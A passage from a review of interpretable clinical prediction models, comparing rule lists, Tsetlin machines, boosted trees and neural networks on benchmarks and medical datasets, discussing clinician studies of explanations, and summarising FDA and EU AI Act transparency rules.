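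The extracted rules scored higher on eight of the ten datasets, but by only about 0.015 on each of the two medical ones. Another extraction method, which turns XGBoost into a single tree, averaged 24.5 rules and scored 0.780, no better than the direct tree.

The rule lists produced by RuleCOSI+ required a reader to check an average of 3.7 conditions per case, including those in earlier rules, compared with 1.6 for the direct trees. The small gain in accuracy therefore came with more than twice as many conditions to check.

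Extraction can help because a good model's predictions are less noisy than real outcomes. Two patients with the same 30% risk may have different outcomes, but the model predicts the same risk for both, which makes the pattern easier for a rule learner to find. The model can also label invented patients, which gives the learner more examples than the hospital's records contain. Both advantages depend on the model being clearly better than simple rules. The Leiden readmission data would be a good test, since XGBoost's AUROC was 0.047 higher than the five rules' AUROC. Extraction had much less to offer in the BOXIT bladder cancer trial, where XGBoost was hardly better than logistic regression.

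A hospital that has already decided to keep its boosted trees or neural network needs approximate rules extracted from that model, with their fidelity stated, or proofs for individual patients, because new rules learned from the records won't explain the model's predictions. If the hospital is still choosing a model, it should test extracted rules against directly learned rules of the same length on new patients.

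## Accuracy across many datasets

The studies discussed so far each compared models on one or a few medical problems, and the result often depended on how well the researchers had tuned the losing model. Benchmarks reduce this dependence by running many models on many datasets under the same conditions. A hospital can't use a benchmark to determine which model will work best for its own patients, but benchmarks show how large a difference to expect between models and which models a new rule learner should have to beat.

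### Boosted trees, neural networks and pretrained models

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 in earlier benchmarks. They rejected the others mostly for being duplicates, very small, artificial or not really tables. For most models, they tried the default setting and 200 random ones, and compared these settings by eight-fold cross-validation within the training data.

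The ranking uses Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means a model should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. The last column gives the average percentage by which a model's error would fall if it matched the best model on each dataset. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is one minus AUROC.

| Model | Type | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
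| TabM | Neural network | 1552 | 6.7% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1446 | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | Tabular foundation model | 1414 | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | Separate trees | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Weighted sum | 919 | 30.6% |

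These scores come from combining many tuned versions of each model, which greatly helps the neural networks. With a single tuned version of each model, CatBoost came first. The leading models, which included both neural networks and boosted trees, did not differ significantly.

TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many tables. Given a hospital's labelled records and a new patient's record, it can predict the patient's outcome without further training. It accepts at most 10,000 training examples and 500 features. Of the 51 datasets, 33 were within these limits, and on those it beat the other models by a large margin. Its rank in the results table is too low because Erickson and colleagues used the results of an untuned random forest for the other 18.

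Some of the researchers had helped develop RealMLP and TabPFNv2, though they published their code and results for others to check. The ranking dates from June 2025 and changes as developers submit new models. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduced a successor to TabPFNv2 that November.

Boosted trees are therefore still a reasonable standard to beat, but beating them is no longer enough to support a claim of the best possible accuracy. A study making that claim with between about 500 and 10,000 patients should also include a tabular foundation model. The Leiden readmission data, with 550 features, would slightly exceed TabPFNv2's limits. The benchmark doesn't cover cohorts as small as those for bladder cancer and peritonitis, because it excluded datasets with fewer than 500 training examples.

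Tuning also matters. XGBoost's rating rose from 1229 with default settings to 1409 with the best single setting, so the tuned version should beat the default version on about 74% of datasets. The default version ranked slightly below a tuned additive model. The bladder cancer study ran XGBoost with a single fixed setting, which probably put it at a real disadvantage.

### Readable models in the same tests

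The additive model loses some accuracy on average, but the margin is usually modest. A single tuned explainable boosting machine, the version a person could inspect, had a rating of 1236, so a single tuned XGBoost should beat it on about 73% of datasets. On a dataset where the best model had an AUROC of 0.85, the average errors would correspond to about 0.834 for XGBoost, 0.824 for the additive model and 0.781 for logistic regression. This conversion is rough, because the averages also include tasks that predict quantities or more than two classes.

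Only about four of the 51 datasets contain patient records, including one on diabetes in Pima women and one on complications after a heart attack. Erickson and colleagues chose only datasets for which a random split was appropriate, so the results don't show how well any model would perform at a new hospital or in a later year.

They included no rule lists or single decision trees. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a more readable kind of neural network and compares it with decision trees, logistic regression and XGBoost on seven datasets. XGBoost had the highest score on six of them and was within 0.002 of the highest on the seventh. The gaps below are in F1, averaged over the classes.

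| Model | Median gap to XGBoost | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNNTab | 0.016 | −0.002 | 0.064 |
| Decision tree | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.190 |
| Logistic regression | 0.149 | 0.015 | 0.616 |

Logistic regression lost only 0.015 on one dataset but more than 0.4 on three others, and this spread matters more here than the median. A single decision tree did far better on those three, scoring 0.932 against 0.358 in the most extreme case. The classes there probably depend on curves or combinations of variables that a plain weighted sum can't represent.

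Billa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, but only among readable models. Seven of their methods predicted yes-or-no outcomes on 79 datasets, with up to 50 tuning trials each. The explainable boosting machine had a slight lead in F1, and naive Bayes did badly. The results for logistic regression, decision trees, optimal sparse trees and the rest overlapped too much to rank them.

Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which model would perform best from a dataset's characteristics, such as size, number of features and class balance, and mostly failed. The one clear pattern was that logistic regression did relatively better, and ordinary decision trees relatively worse, when a single variable separated the classes well. A hospital therefore has to try several readable models. The study didn't include boosted trees, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using any of the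 seven models instead.

The optimal sparse trees come from GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree. Hong and Chen (2026) explain in *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* that finding the best tree is a hard problem, and some exact methods accept only yes-or-no features. In the benchmark, GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree learner, and its trees were much smaller and slightly less accurate. On its five Dutch tasks, EXPLORE's thorough search also produced models that were shorter but not more accurate.

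### Logistic regression in clinical studies

The poor result for linear models in TabArena seems to contradict a well-known finding from medicine. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 clinical studies that made 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by enough to raise an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage therefore came from flawed comparisons.

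Later clinical studies partly support this. Logistic regression performed about as well as XGBoost on the Leiden readmission data and in the BOXIT bladder cancer trial, but it had performed worse than boosting in Caruana and colleagues' much larger 2015 readmission study.

These findings can all be true. Many clinical cohorts are small, and doctors have often chosen the variables because risk rises or falls steadily with them, so a weighted sum suits such data well. Most of the TabArena datasets come from other fields, where a model may have more examples and more complicated patterns to learn from.

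### Tsetlin machines with weighted clauses

A plain Tsetlin machine can give a reliable pattern more influence only by learning the same clause several times. Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin (2020), in *Extending the Tsetlin Machine with Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability*, replaced these copies with whole-number weights, so a clause with a weight of 5 counts as five identical clauses. During training, a clause's weight can rise by one when the clause correctly matches an example of its own class and fall by one when it matches an example of the other class. A weight of zero switches the clause off.

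They tested the method on five small datasets, three of them medical. One concerned breast cancer recurrence and another heart disease. In the third, Liver Disorders, the task was to predict from blood tests whether people drank at least three half-pints of alcohol a day. The results are averages over 50 trials, each using 80% of the data for training. Each cell gives F1, then accuracy.

| Dataset | Weighted Tsetlin machine | Plain Tsetlin machine | XGBoost | Explainable boosting machine |
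|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer recurrence | 0.511 / 0.604 | 0.531 / 0.703 | 0.367 / 0.719 | 0.389 / 0.745 |
| Liver Disorders | 0.680 / 0.576 | 0.648 / 0.533 | 0.656 / 0.635 | 0.710 / 0.629 |
| Heart disease | 0.740 / 0.743 | 0.687 / 0.672 | 0.701 / 0.788 | 0.783 / 0.824 |

The weighted Tsetlin machine had the highest average F1 across all five datasets, at 0.777, but its lead over the explainable boosting machine, at 0.775, is negligible. The plain Tsetlin machine averaged 0.762 and XGBoost 0.728. The paper's summary lists the last three of these averages under the wrong methods; the pairings here follow from its tables.

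The lead over XGBoost is larger but not very convincing either. On all three medical datasets, the weighted machine had a higher F1 than XGBoost but a lower accuracy. In the breast cancer data, the cancer returned in 85 of the 286 patients. Predicting a recurrence for everyone would give an F1 of about 0.46, well above XGBoost's, and predicting none would give an accuracy of about 0.70, well above the weighted machine's. On Liver Disorders, the reported figures imply that about 60% of people were in the positive class. Labelling everyone positive would then give an F1 of about 0.75, higher than any tested model's.

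The F1 scores on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence of which model is better. The heart disease dataset is a more informative test, and the explainable boosting machine had the best results there on both measures.

The weights did make the models much shorter. Abeyrathna and colleagues report an average of 147 literals, compared with 961 for the plain machine. They seem to have chosen the number of clauses using scores from the same trials, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

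### Predicting drug activity

Tsetlin machines have done best against XGBoost on molecular data. Clarke, Cmelo and colleagues (2026), in *The Tsetlin Machine*, predicted whether a molecule acts strongly on a particular protein. They used five datasets of 2,294 to 3,672 molecules each. Three were for opioid receptors, and two were for CYP2D6 and CYP3A4, enzymes that break down drugs.

They described each molecule in two ways. One was a fingerprint of 2,048 yes-or-no features that record which small pieces of chemical structure are present. The other was a set of 200 numerical properties, and they used cut-offs to turn each property into ten yes-or-no features. XGBoost and the random forest received the same binned features as the Tsetlin machine.

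The team repeated five-fold cross-validation five times, which gave 25 test results per model, and used 50 tuning trials for each training set. They ran this procedure with random splits, then again with splits that grouped molecules by core structure, so that the test molecules had cores absent from the training data. They counted the Tsetlin machine as better only if it was significantly ahead of both rivals, and as worse if it was significantly behind either one.

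| Input | Better | Equivalent | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Binned properties | 15 | 13 | 12 |

With five datasets, two kinds of split and four measures, each row should add up to 40. The first adds up to 35, so five results are missing. Even if all five were bad, the Tsetlin machine would still have done well on fingerprints.

The Tsetlin machine's margins were often small. For the mu opioid receptor, the main target of morphine, its precision was 0.027 higher than XGBoost's and its AUROC was only slightly higher. Its lead was larger for CYP3A4, but only about 80 molecules in that dataset were active, or 16 per test fold. The 25 test results also reuse the same molecules, so they are not independent, and the p-values probably make the differences look more certain than they are. The Tsetlin machine had 800 clauses in this comparison, while the two models it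 was compared with had 100 trees each.

The researchers include Granmo, who invented the Tsetlin machine, and the team set a strict definition of "better" to offset its own bias. The clauses were slow to read. The five molecules that the mu receptor model ranked highest matched an average of 68 clauses each.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that Tsetlin machines are limited on continuous properties. The 12 worse results support this, but they don't show how much the binning reduced accuracy, because no model received the original numbers. XGBoost can choose its own cut-offs, so its lead might have been larger with the original numbers. For medicine, this suggests trying Tsetlin machines first on data that are already yes-or-no, such as lists of diagnoses and drugs.

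### What a fixed cut-off loses

Any model with few cut-offs is at a disadvantage with continuous measurements. Suppose the risk of a disease rises steadily from 0% at age 40 to 40% at age 90, and a clinic has equal numbers of patients of every age in that range. A rule with one cut-off at 65 gives everyone below it an estimated risk of 10% and everyone above it 30%. A 64-year-old with a true risk of 19.2% gets 10%, while a 66-year-old with a true risk of 20.8% gets 30%. The 64-year-old also gets the same estimate as a 41-year-old, whose true risk is below 1%.

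The cut-off catches 75% of the patients who get the disease and correctly clears 56% of the others, so its AUROC is 0.656. Ranking patients by exact age would give 0.708. More cut-offs recover most of the difference:

| Cut-offs | Age groups | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.685 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.695 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.706 |
| Exact age | – | 0.708 |

A model that sorts cases into k equal groups keeps 1 − 1/k² of the exact ranking's lead over guessing. It therefore loses a quarter of that lead with one cut-off (two groups) and a sixteenth with three (four groups). The loss of 0.052 from a single cut-off is about equal to XGBoost's lead over the five readmission rules in Leiden, though those rules used several variables.

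A softer boundary also helps. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, describe a network that learns its own bins and at first lets a patient belong partly to several. A patient's share in each bin is proportional to

exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

where x is the measurement, μ is the centre of the bin and σ sets how gradual the boundary is. With bins centred at 50 and 80 and σ = 10, a 64-year-old belongs 57% to the younger bin and 43% to the older one. Combining the two risks in those proportions gives 18.5%, close to the true 19.2%. Later in training, the network switches to fixed bins so that people can read them, and the jump at the boundary returns.

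### Sample size, noise, interactions and the number of rules

Finer groups are useful only if each has enough patients to estimate its risk. If the clinic had 330 patients, as in the bladder cancer study, ten age groups would have 33 patients each. The standard error of a 20% risk would be about 7 percentage points, but neighbouring groups differ by only 4. With 33,000 patients, the standard error would fall to 0.7 points. A flexible model can therefore gain more from a large dataset than a short rule can. Logistic regression needs only one weight for age and would rank these patients correctly even with modest data, which helps explain its good results in small cohorts.

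Billa and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used symbolic regression to predict quantities. It did very well on small datasets but fell behind other methods on larger ones, and longer training didn't help. The formulas stayed very short no matter how much data there was, probably because the program penalised complexity too strongly.

Errors in recorded outcomes narrow the measured gap between models. If the clinic's records gave the wrong outcome for a random 10% of patients, the AUROC of exact age would fall from 0.708 to about 0.639 and that of the single cut-off from 0.656 to 0.604, narrowing the gap from 0.052 to 0.035. Poorly recorded outcomes can therefore make two models look almost equal even when one is clearly better at ranking patients by their true risk.

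A rule such as "penicillin AND rash" captures an interaction directly, whereas logistic regression captures it only if someone adds the combination as a variable. But many medical risks add up, and AND-rules express sums badly. For example, doctors usually treat pneumonia as severe when at least three of the five CURB-65 conditions hold. A points score can express this in one line, but a rule set without negations needs ten rules of three conditions each. If the rule set were limited to five rules and all the combinations were equally common, it would miss half of the patients who have exactly three conditions.

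A model's accuracy depends on its form as well as its size. At every size tested in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), rule sets extracted from a large ensemble predicted better than small tree-based models trained directly on the data. The paper suggests this is because rule sets are more flexible than small collections of trees.

The number of rules a model needs varies greatly between datasets. For the mu opioid receptor, the Tsetlin machine outperformed XGBoost and the random forest only with 400 clauses or more, and further clauses added little. For CYP3A4, 100 clauses were enough. In the breast cancer data, the weighted Tsetlin machine had an F1 of 0.51 with two or ten clauses, but only 0.07 with 100. Limiting the number of rules can therefore improve accuracy when there are few patients to learn from.

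## How readable the rules are, and what clinicians and regulators do with them

The five readmission rules from Leiden contain ten conditions in total, so a doctor can check the model by reading all of it, which takes about a minute. The Norwegian allergy model also consists of rules, but a doctor could not check it by reading because it had 500 clauses, each of which could use any of 38,876 words and phrases or their negations.

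### Readable clauses, unreadable votes

Tsetlin clauses are also hard to interpret because each one only casts a vote, whereas a patient who matches one of the Leiden rules gets the risk printed beside it. If 40 positive and 37 negative clauses match a patient's record, the vote is +3 and the machine predicts an allergy. A doctor could understand each of the 77 clauses, but removing any one of them would leave the prediction unchanged, so no single clause explains it. To find out whether a small change in the record would reverse the prediction, the doctor would also have to check the 423 clauses that did not match, because some might match after the change.

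Sharma, Granmo and Jiao (2022), in *On the Equivalence of the Weighted Tsetlin Machine and the Perceptron*, compare this vote with the simplest kind of neural network. They write the weighted machine's condition for predicting a class as

w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ − T ≥ 0

where Cᵢ is 1 if clause i matches and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the clause's weight (counted as negative if the clause votes against the class), and T is a threshold. A perceptron uses the same formula, with its inputs in place of the clauses. The training steps also correspond, because a perceptron with a learning rate of 1 raises or lowers its weights by one in the same way.

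The equivalence covers only the weights and takes the clauses as given, so it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Sharma and colleagues also have to make T a trainable weight, although the user fixes it in an ordinary Tsetlin machine. They then apply a classic theorem, which guarantees that a perceptron will learn to classify every training example correctly if some set of weights can do so. The theorem assumes fixed inputs, but a Tsetlin machine's clauses keep changing while it learns the weights. For the clauses, the paper offers a conjecture supported by simulations, and the proofs it cites cover only rules with one or two features.

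A Tsetlin machine can learn rules that a perceptron working directly on the data cannot, such as "exactly one of two features is present". On a small dataset of flower measurements, Sharma and colleagues report accuracies of 96% for the Tsetlin machine, 94% for a neural network with one hidden layer and 89% for a perceptron.

That last network is the closest comparison, because it also learns features and adds them up with weights. The Tsetlin machine's advantage is that a person can read each of its features as a list of conditions. But the final sum is no easier to follow than in a logistic regression with 500 terms, which few doctors would call transparent. Anyone who claims that a Tsetlin machine is transparent therefore needs to state how many clauses it has and how long they are.

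The paper's example of interpretability takes the ten positive clauses with the highest weights for each type of flower, joins them with OR and simplifies the result, rather than using the sum. One expression is "x₁₀ OR x₁₄ OR x₁₅ OR x₃". This is easy to read, but it leaves out the weights, the negative clauses and the other positive ones. The expressions can also conflict. The first type's expression holds whenever x₁₀ is true and the third type's holds whenever x₁₅ is false, so a flower could satisfy both unless the features rule out that combination.

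### Limits on clause size

One remedy is to keep the clauses short, and the specificity s already affects their length. In twelve clauses that Sharma and colleagues print for each setting, the average is 4.2 conditions with s = 10 and 2.3 with s = 2. Both settings reached 95% accuracy, but s = 2 needed 350 passes through the data, while s = 10 needed 250.

*Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues, 2023) directly limits the number of conditions in a clause. When a clause exceeds the limit, Type I feedback treats it as if it had not matched, so its conditions can only move towards exclusion until the clause is short enough. Type II feedback is unchanged and can temporarily push a clause over the limit. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of conditions per clause in brackets.

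| Dataset | Limit of 1 | Best limit tested | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports news (BBC Sports) | 98.7% (1.6) | 99.1% (1.9) | 94.1% (44.1) |
| Types of question (TREC) | 91.8% (1.1) | 93.2% (1.1) | 85.8% (96.2) |
| Reuters, 8 topics | 95.1% (1.1) | 95.3% (1.4) | 95.8% (21.8) |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 81.6% (1.1) | 87.7% (4.1) | 84.2% (27.0) |
| California housing | 59.3% (1.1) | 65.3% (18.5) | 65.8% (20.2) |

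On sports news, the percentages are consistent with two mistakes at the best limit on clause length and 13 without a limit, in a test set of 222 articles. The paper seems to compare the limits on the test data, which favours the best one. But the model made four mistakes or fewer at every limit tried, so long clauses were clearly unnecessary on this dataset.

Clauses for the question dataset average 1.1 conditions, so most must consist of a single word. A vote among single words is a weighted sum, so the most readable Tsetlin machine here is almost a perceptron on the raw words. On the housing data, by contrast, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.2% when clauses averaged about three conditions, and longer clauses added a little more. Hospital measurements may behave more like the housing data, because a useful range such as "potassium between 3.5 and 5" takes two conditions.

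Shortening the clauses also doesn't reduce how many there are. The sports news model had 8,000, which would take about 22 hours to read at ten seconds each. Some are probably duplicates, which could be merged into single clauses with integer weights.

### Scores and pictures instead of clauses

Blakely and Granmo (2020), in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, accept that reading clauses one by one does not work for models with thousands of them. They calculate importance scores from the clauses instead. The score of a condition for the whole model is

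importance = positive clauses that contain the condition / all clauses

If "penicillin" appears in 60 of the 250 positive clauses in a 500-clause model, its score is 60/500 = 0.12. For a single patient, the method counts only the positive clauses that match the record. If nine of these contain "penicillin", its score is 9. For a measurement such as age, the software adds the scores of all its cut-offs.

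These scores need no second model and no sampling, so they are exact counts. But they leave out much of what the clauses contain, including which words occurred together and all of the negative clauses. If "penicillin" appeared in nine matching clauses for an allergy and nine against, it would score 9 even though the votes of those clauses cancelled out. Blakely and Granmo report that their scores correspond with SHAP values. That supports the method, but it also means a hospital that reads a large Tsetlin machine this way gets roughly the information it could get from boosted trees with SHAP.

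For images, *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) draws all the matching positive clauses on top of each other. The paper states that individual clauses cannot explain a prediction unless one considers how they interact. Its model for recognising features of celebrity faces had 25,000 clauses and an F1 score of 86.6%, compared with 88.1% for a standard neural network. The combined picture again leaves out the votes against a class, and the picture that represents a whole class is only an approximation. These pictures therefore have some of the weaknesses of a heat map, although a user could still look up the clauses behind them.

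### How people cope with longer rules

The evidence that shorter models are easier to understand is mixed. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews studies in which people struggled with larger models, but also describes a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which larger models seemed more understandable. The review suggests that most of the studies tested whether people could follow a model, while Allahyari and Lavesson asked how understandable it seemed, which also depends on what people already know. A doctor, for example, may find a rule with one condition easy to follow but too crude to believe.

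Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured the first kind of understanding. They wrote rule sets about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive.

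Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds to the response time, or about one second per line. Each new concept, a named combination of conditions that the reader had to look up, added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the conditions appeared directly in the rules instead of under a new name. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect.

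None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Participants made more errors on questions about a changed situation than when applying the rules. In medicine, such a question might be "would this patient still be at high risk if the breathing rate fell?"

The results are reassuring for a set of five or ten rules, but they don't show how readable 500 clauses would be. Named concepts may also slow doctors down less than they slowed the participants, because doctors already know what "kidney failure" means. More importantly, the rules in this experiment were right by definition, so participants only had to follow them and never had to decide whether a rule was dangerous.

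### Clear models and unnoticed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people noticed a model's mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight. Half of the groups could see how much each feature added to the price, while the rest saw only the model's estimate. The researchers chose apartments so that the two models gave identical estimates for nearly all of them, and any difference in behaviour would come from how they presented the model.

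In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its estimates no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though following the model would have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments.

To test whether people corrected the model's errors, the experiment used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and therefore overestimated the price. People who could see this figure corrected the estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's estimate.

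The later experiments suggest that too much information had distracted people from the apartment's odd combination of rooms. When people made their own estimates before seeing the model, those with clear models corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of the clear models almost disappeared. A hospital could similarly ask doctors for their own judgement first and flag patients who differ from the training data.

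This contradicts the pneumonia case less than it seems to, because the people involved had different tasks. The doctors in Pittsburgh considered the asthma rule while deciding whether to use a model at all, whereas the apartment buyers judged one case at a time and nobody asked them to look for faults in the model. The buyers were also laypeople using a weighted sum, so doctors reading rules might do better. Still, the experiments show that displaying a readable model to its users is a poor substitute for having someone examine it beforehand.

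### Clinicians and explanations of black boxes

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each viewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

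An ordinary model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not offset the harm even though they revealed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses, in patients over 80.

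The explanations were post-hoc and highlighted information the model had used. A written rule such as "IF age >= 80 THEN pneumonia" might be easier to reject, but the study did not test one.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that clinicians' existing attitude to AI and whether its advice was correct had more consistent effects than explanations did.

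*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites an experiment in which clinicians did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they were given explanations. The benefit probably depends on the explanation and on how obvious the mistake is, so one successful study cannot establish that a different explanation will protect patients.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, July 2026) compared rules with two other kinds of explanation. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians saw five synthetic patients whom a neural network had classified as likely to deteriorate. One explanation scored the importance of each measurement, another showed which changes would lower the risk, and the third was an if-then rule found by Anchors. Participants rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

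| Type of explanation | Increased trust in the prediction | Was understandable |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Changes that lower the risk | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| If-then rule | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Clinicians rated the rules slightly lower than the importance scores on both questions. This is weak evidence against rule-based models, because these rules described a neural network and contained conditions such as "lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission". Of the 38 participants, 32 preferred a short list of the main conditions to the full rule. The study measured opinions about high-risk predictions that an expert had judged realistic. It therefore cannot show whether any explanation would help clinicians catch a mistake, and greater trust in a wrong prediction would be harmful.

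*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller pilot in which eight clinicians assessed the heart-attack risk of ten synthetic patients, then saw a neural network's prediction with an explanation. The paper reports that trust and diagnostic accuracy increased, but also raises concerns about over-reliance. The pilot had no group that saw predictions alone, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. The data scientists considered charts from LIME simple, but clinicians in the accompanying workshops found them too slow to interpret in practice.

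### The missing test of readable models

All of these clinical experiments study explanations added to a prediction. Controlled tests in which clinicians use an inherently interpretable model seem to be very rare. Brown and colleagues list ten earlier user studies with clinicians and describe each as an evaluation of one or more types of explanation.

The closest evidence for readable models comes from the small inspections in Leiden, Münster and Indonesia, where clinicians were able to criticise the models they read. These inspections had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether readable models help clinicians find more faults or make better decisions.

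Researchers could adapt the design of the apartment experiments to answer the question. They would give clinicians either a short rule set or a black box with identical predictions, and plant a fault like the asthma rule in both. They would count how many clinicians found the fault when reviewing the model, and how many followed it when treating a patient. Both situations should be tested because the apartment results suggest that people may miss faults during a decision that they would notice in a review.

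### What American and European law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so they do not have to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it finalized in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The FDA asks developers to describe the method, data and validation in plain language.

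The test does not require a readable model, but a short rule set should make it easier to pass because the doctor can see the rule, the patient's values and the number of earlier patients behind the estimate. A list of 500 clauses would disclose the whole model, but a doctor could hardly use it to review a recommendation during a consultation.

The Act's exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as an ECG, so a program that detects premature beats would be a medical device even if cardiologists could read every clause of its rules. A model that does not qualify for the exemption can still go through the FDA's medical device review, and the agency has authorised many neural networks this way.

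The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for hospitals and other users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Padmanabhan and colleagues summarise the transparency duty as disclosing a system's use, purpose and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much and disregard its output.

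These duties do not require a readable model. The Act requires information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable". A separate right to an explanation of individual decisions covers certain listed uses, including emergency triage, but not medical devices in general.

As adopted, the Act applies its high-risk duties to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. Developers planning a product will need to check which dates are in force.

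British regulators have expressed a mild preference for readable models. The working group behind the heart-attack pilot, convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, compared logistic regression (AUROC 0.90), a random forest (0.96) and a neural network (0.80). Alattal and colleagues report that the regulators thought simpler models might be more suitable if they performed comparably. This is advice from an expert group, not a legal requirement, and it leaves open how much accuracy a hospital may give up for a readable model.
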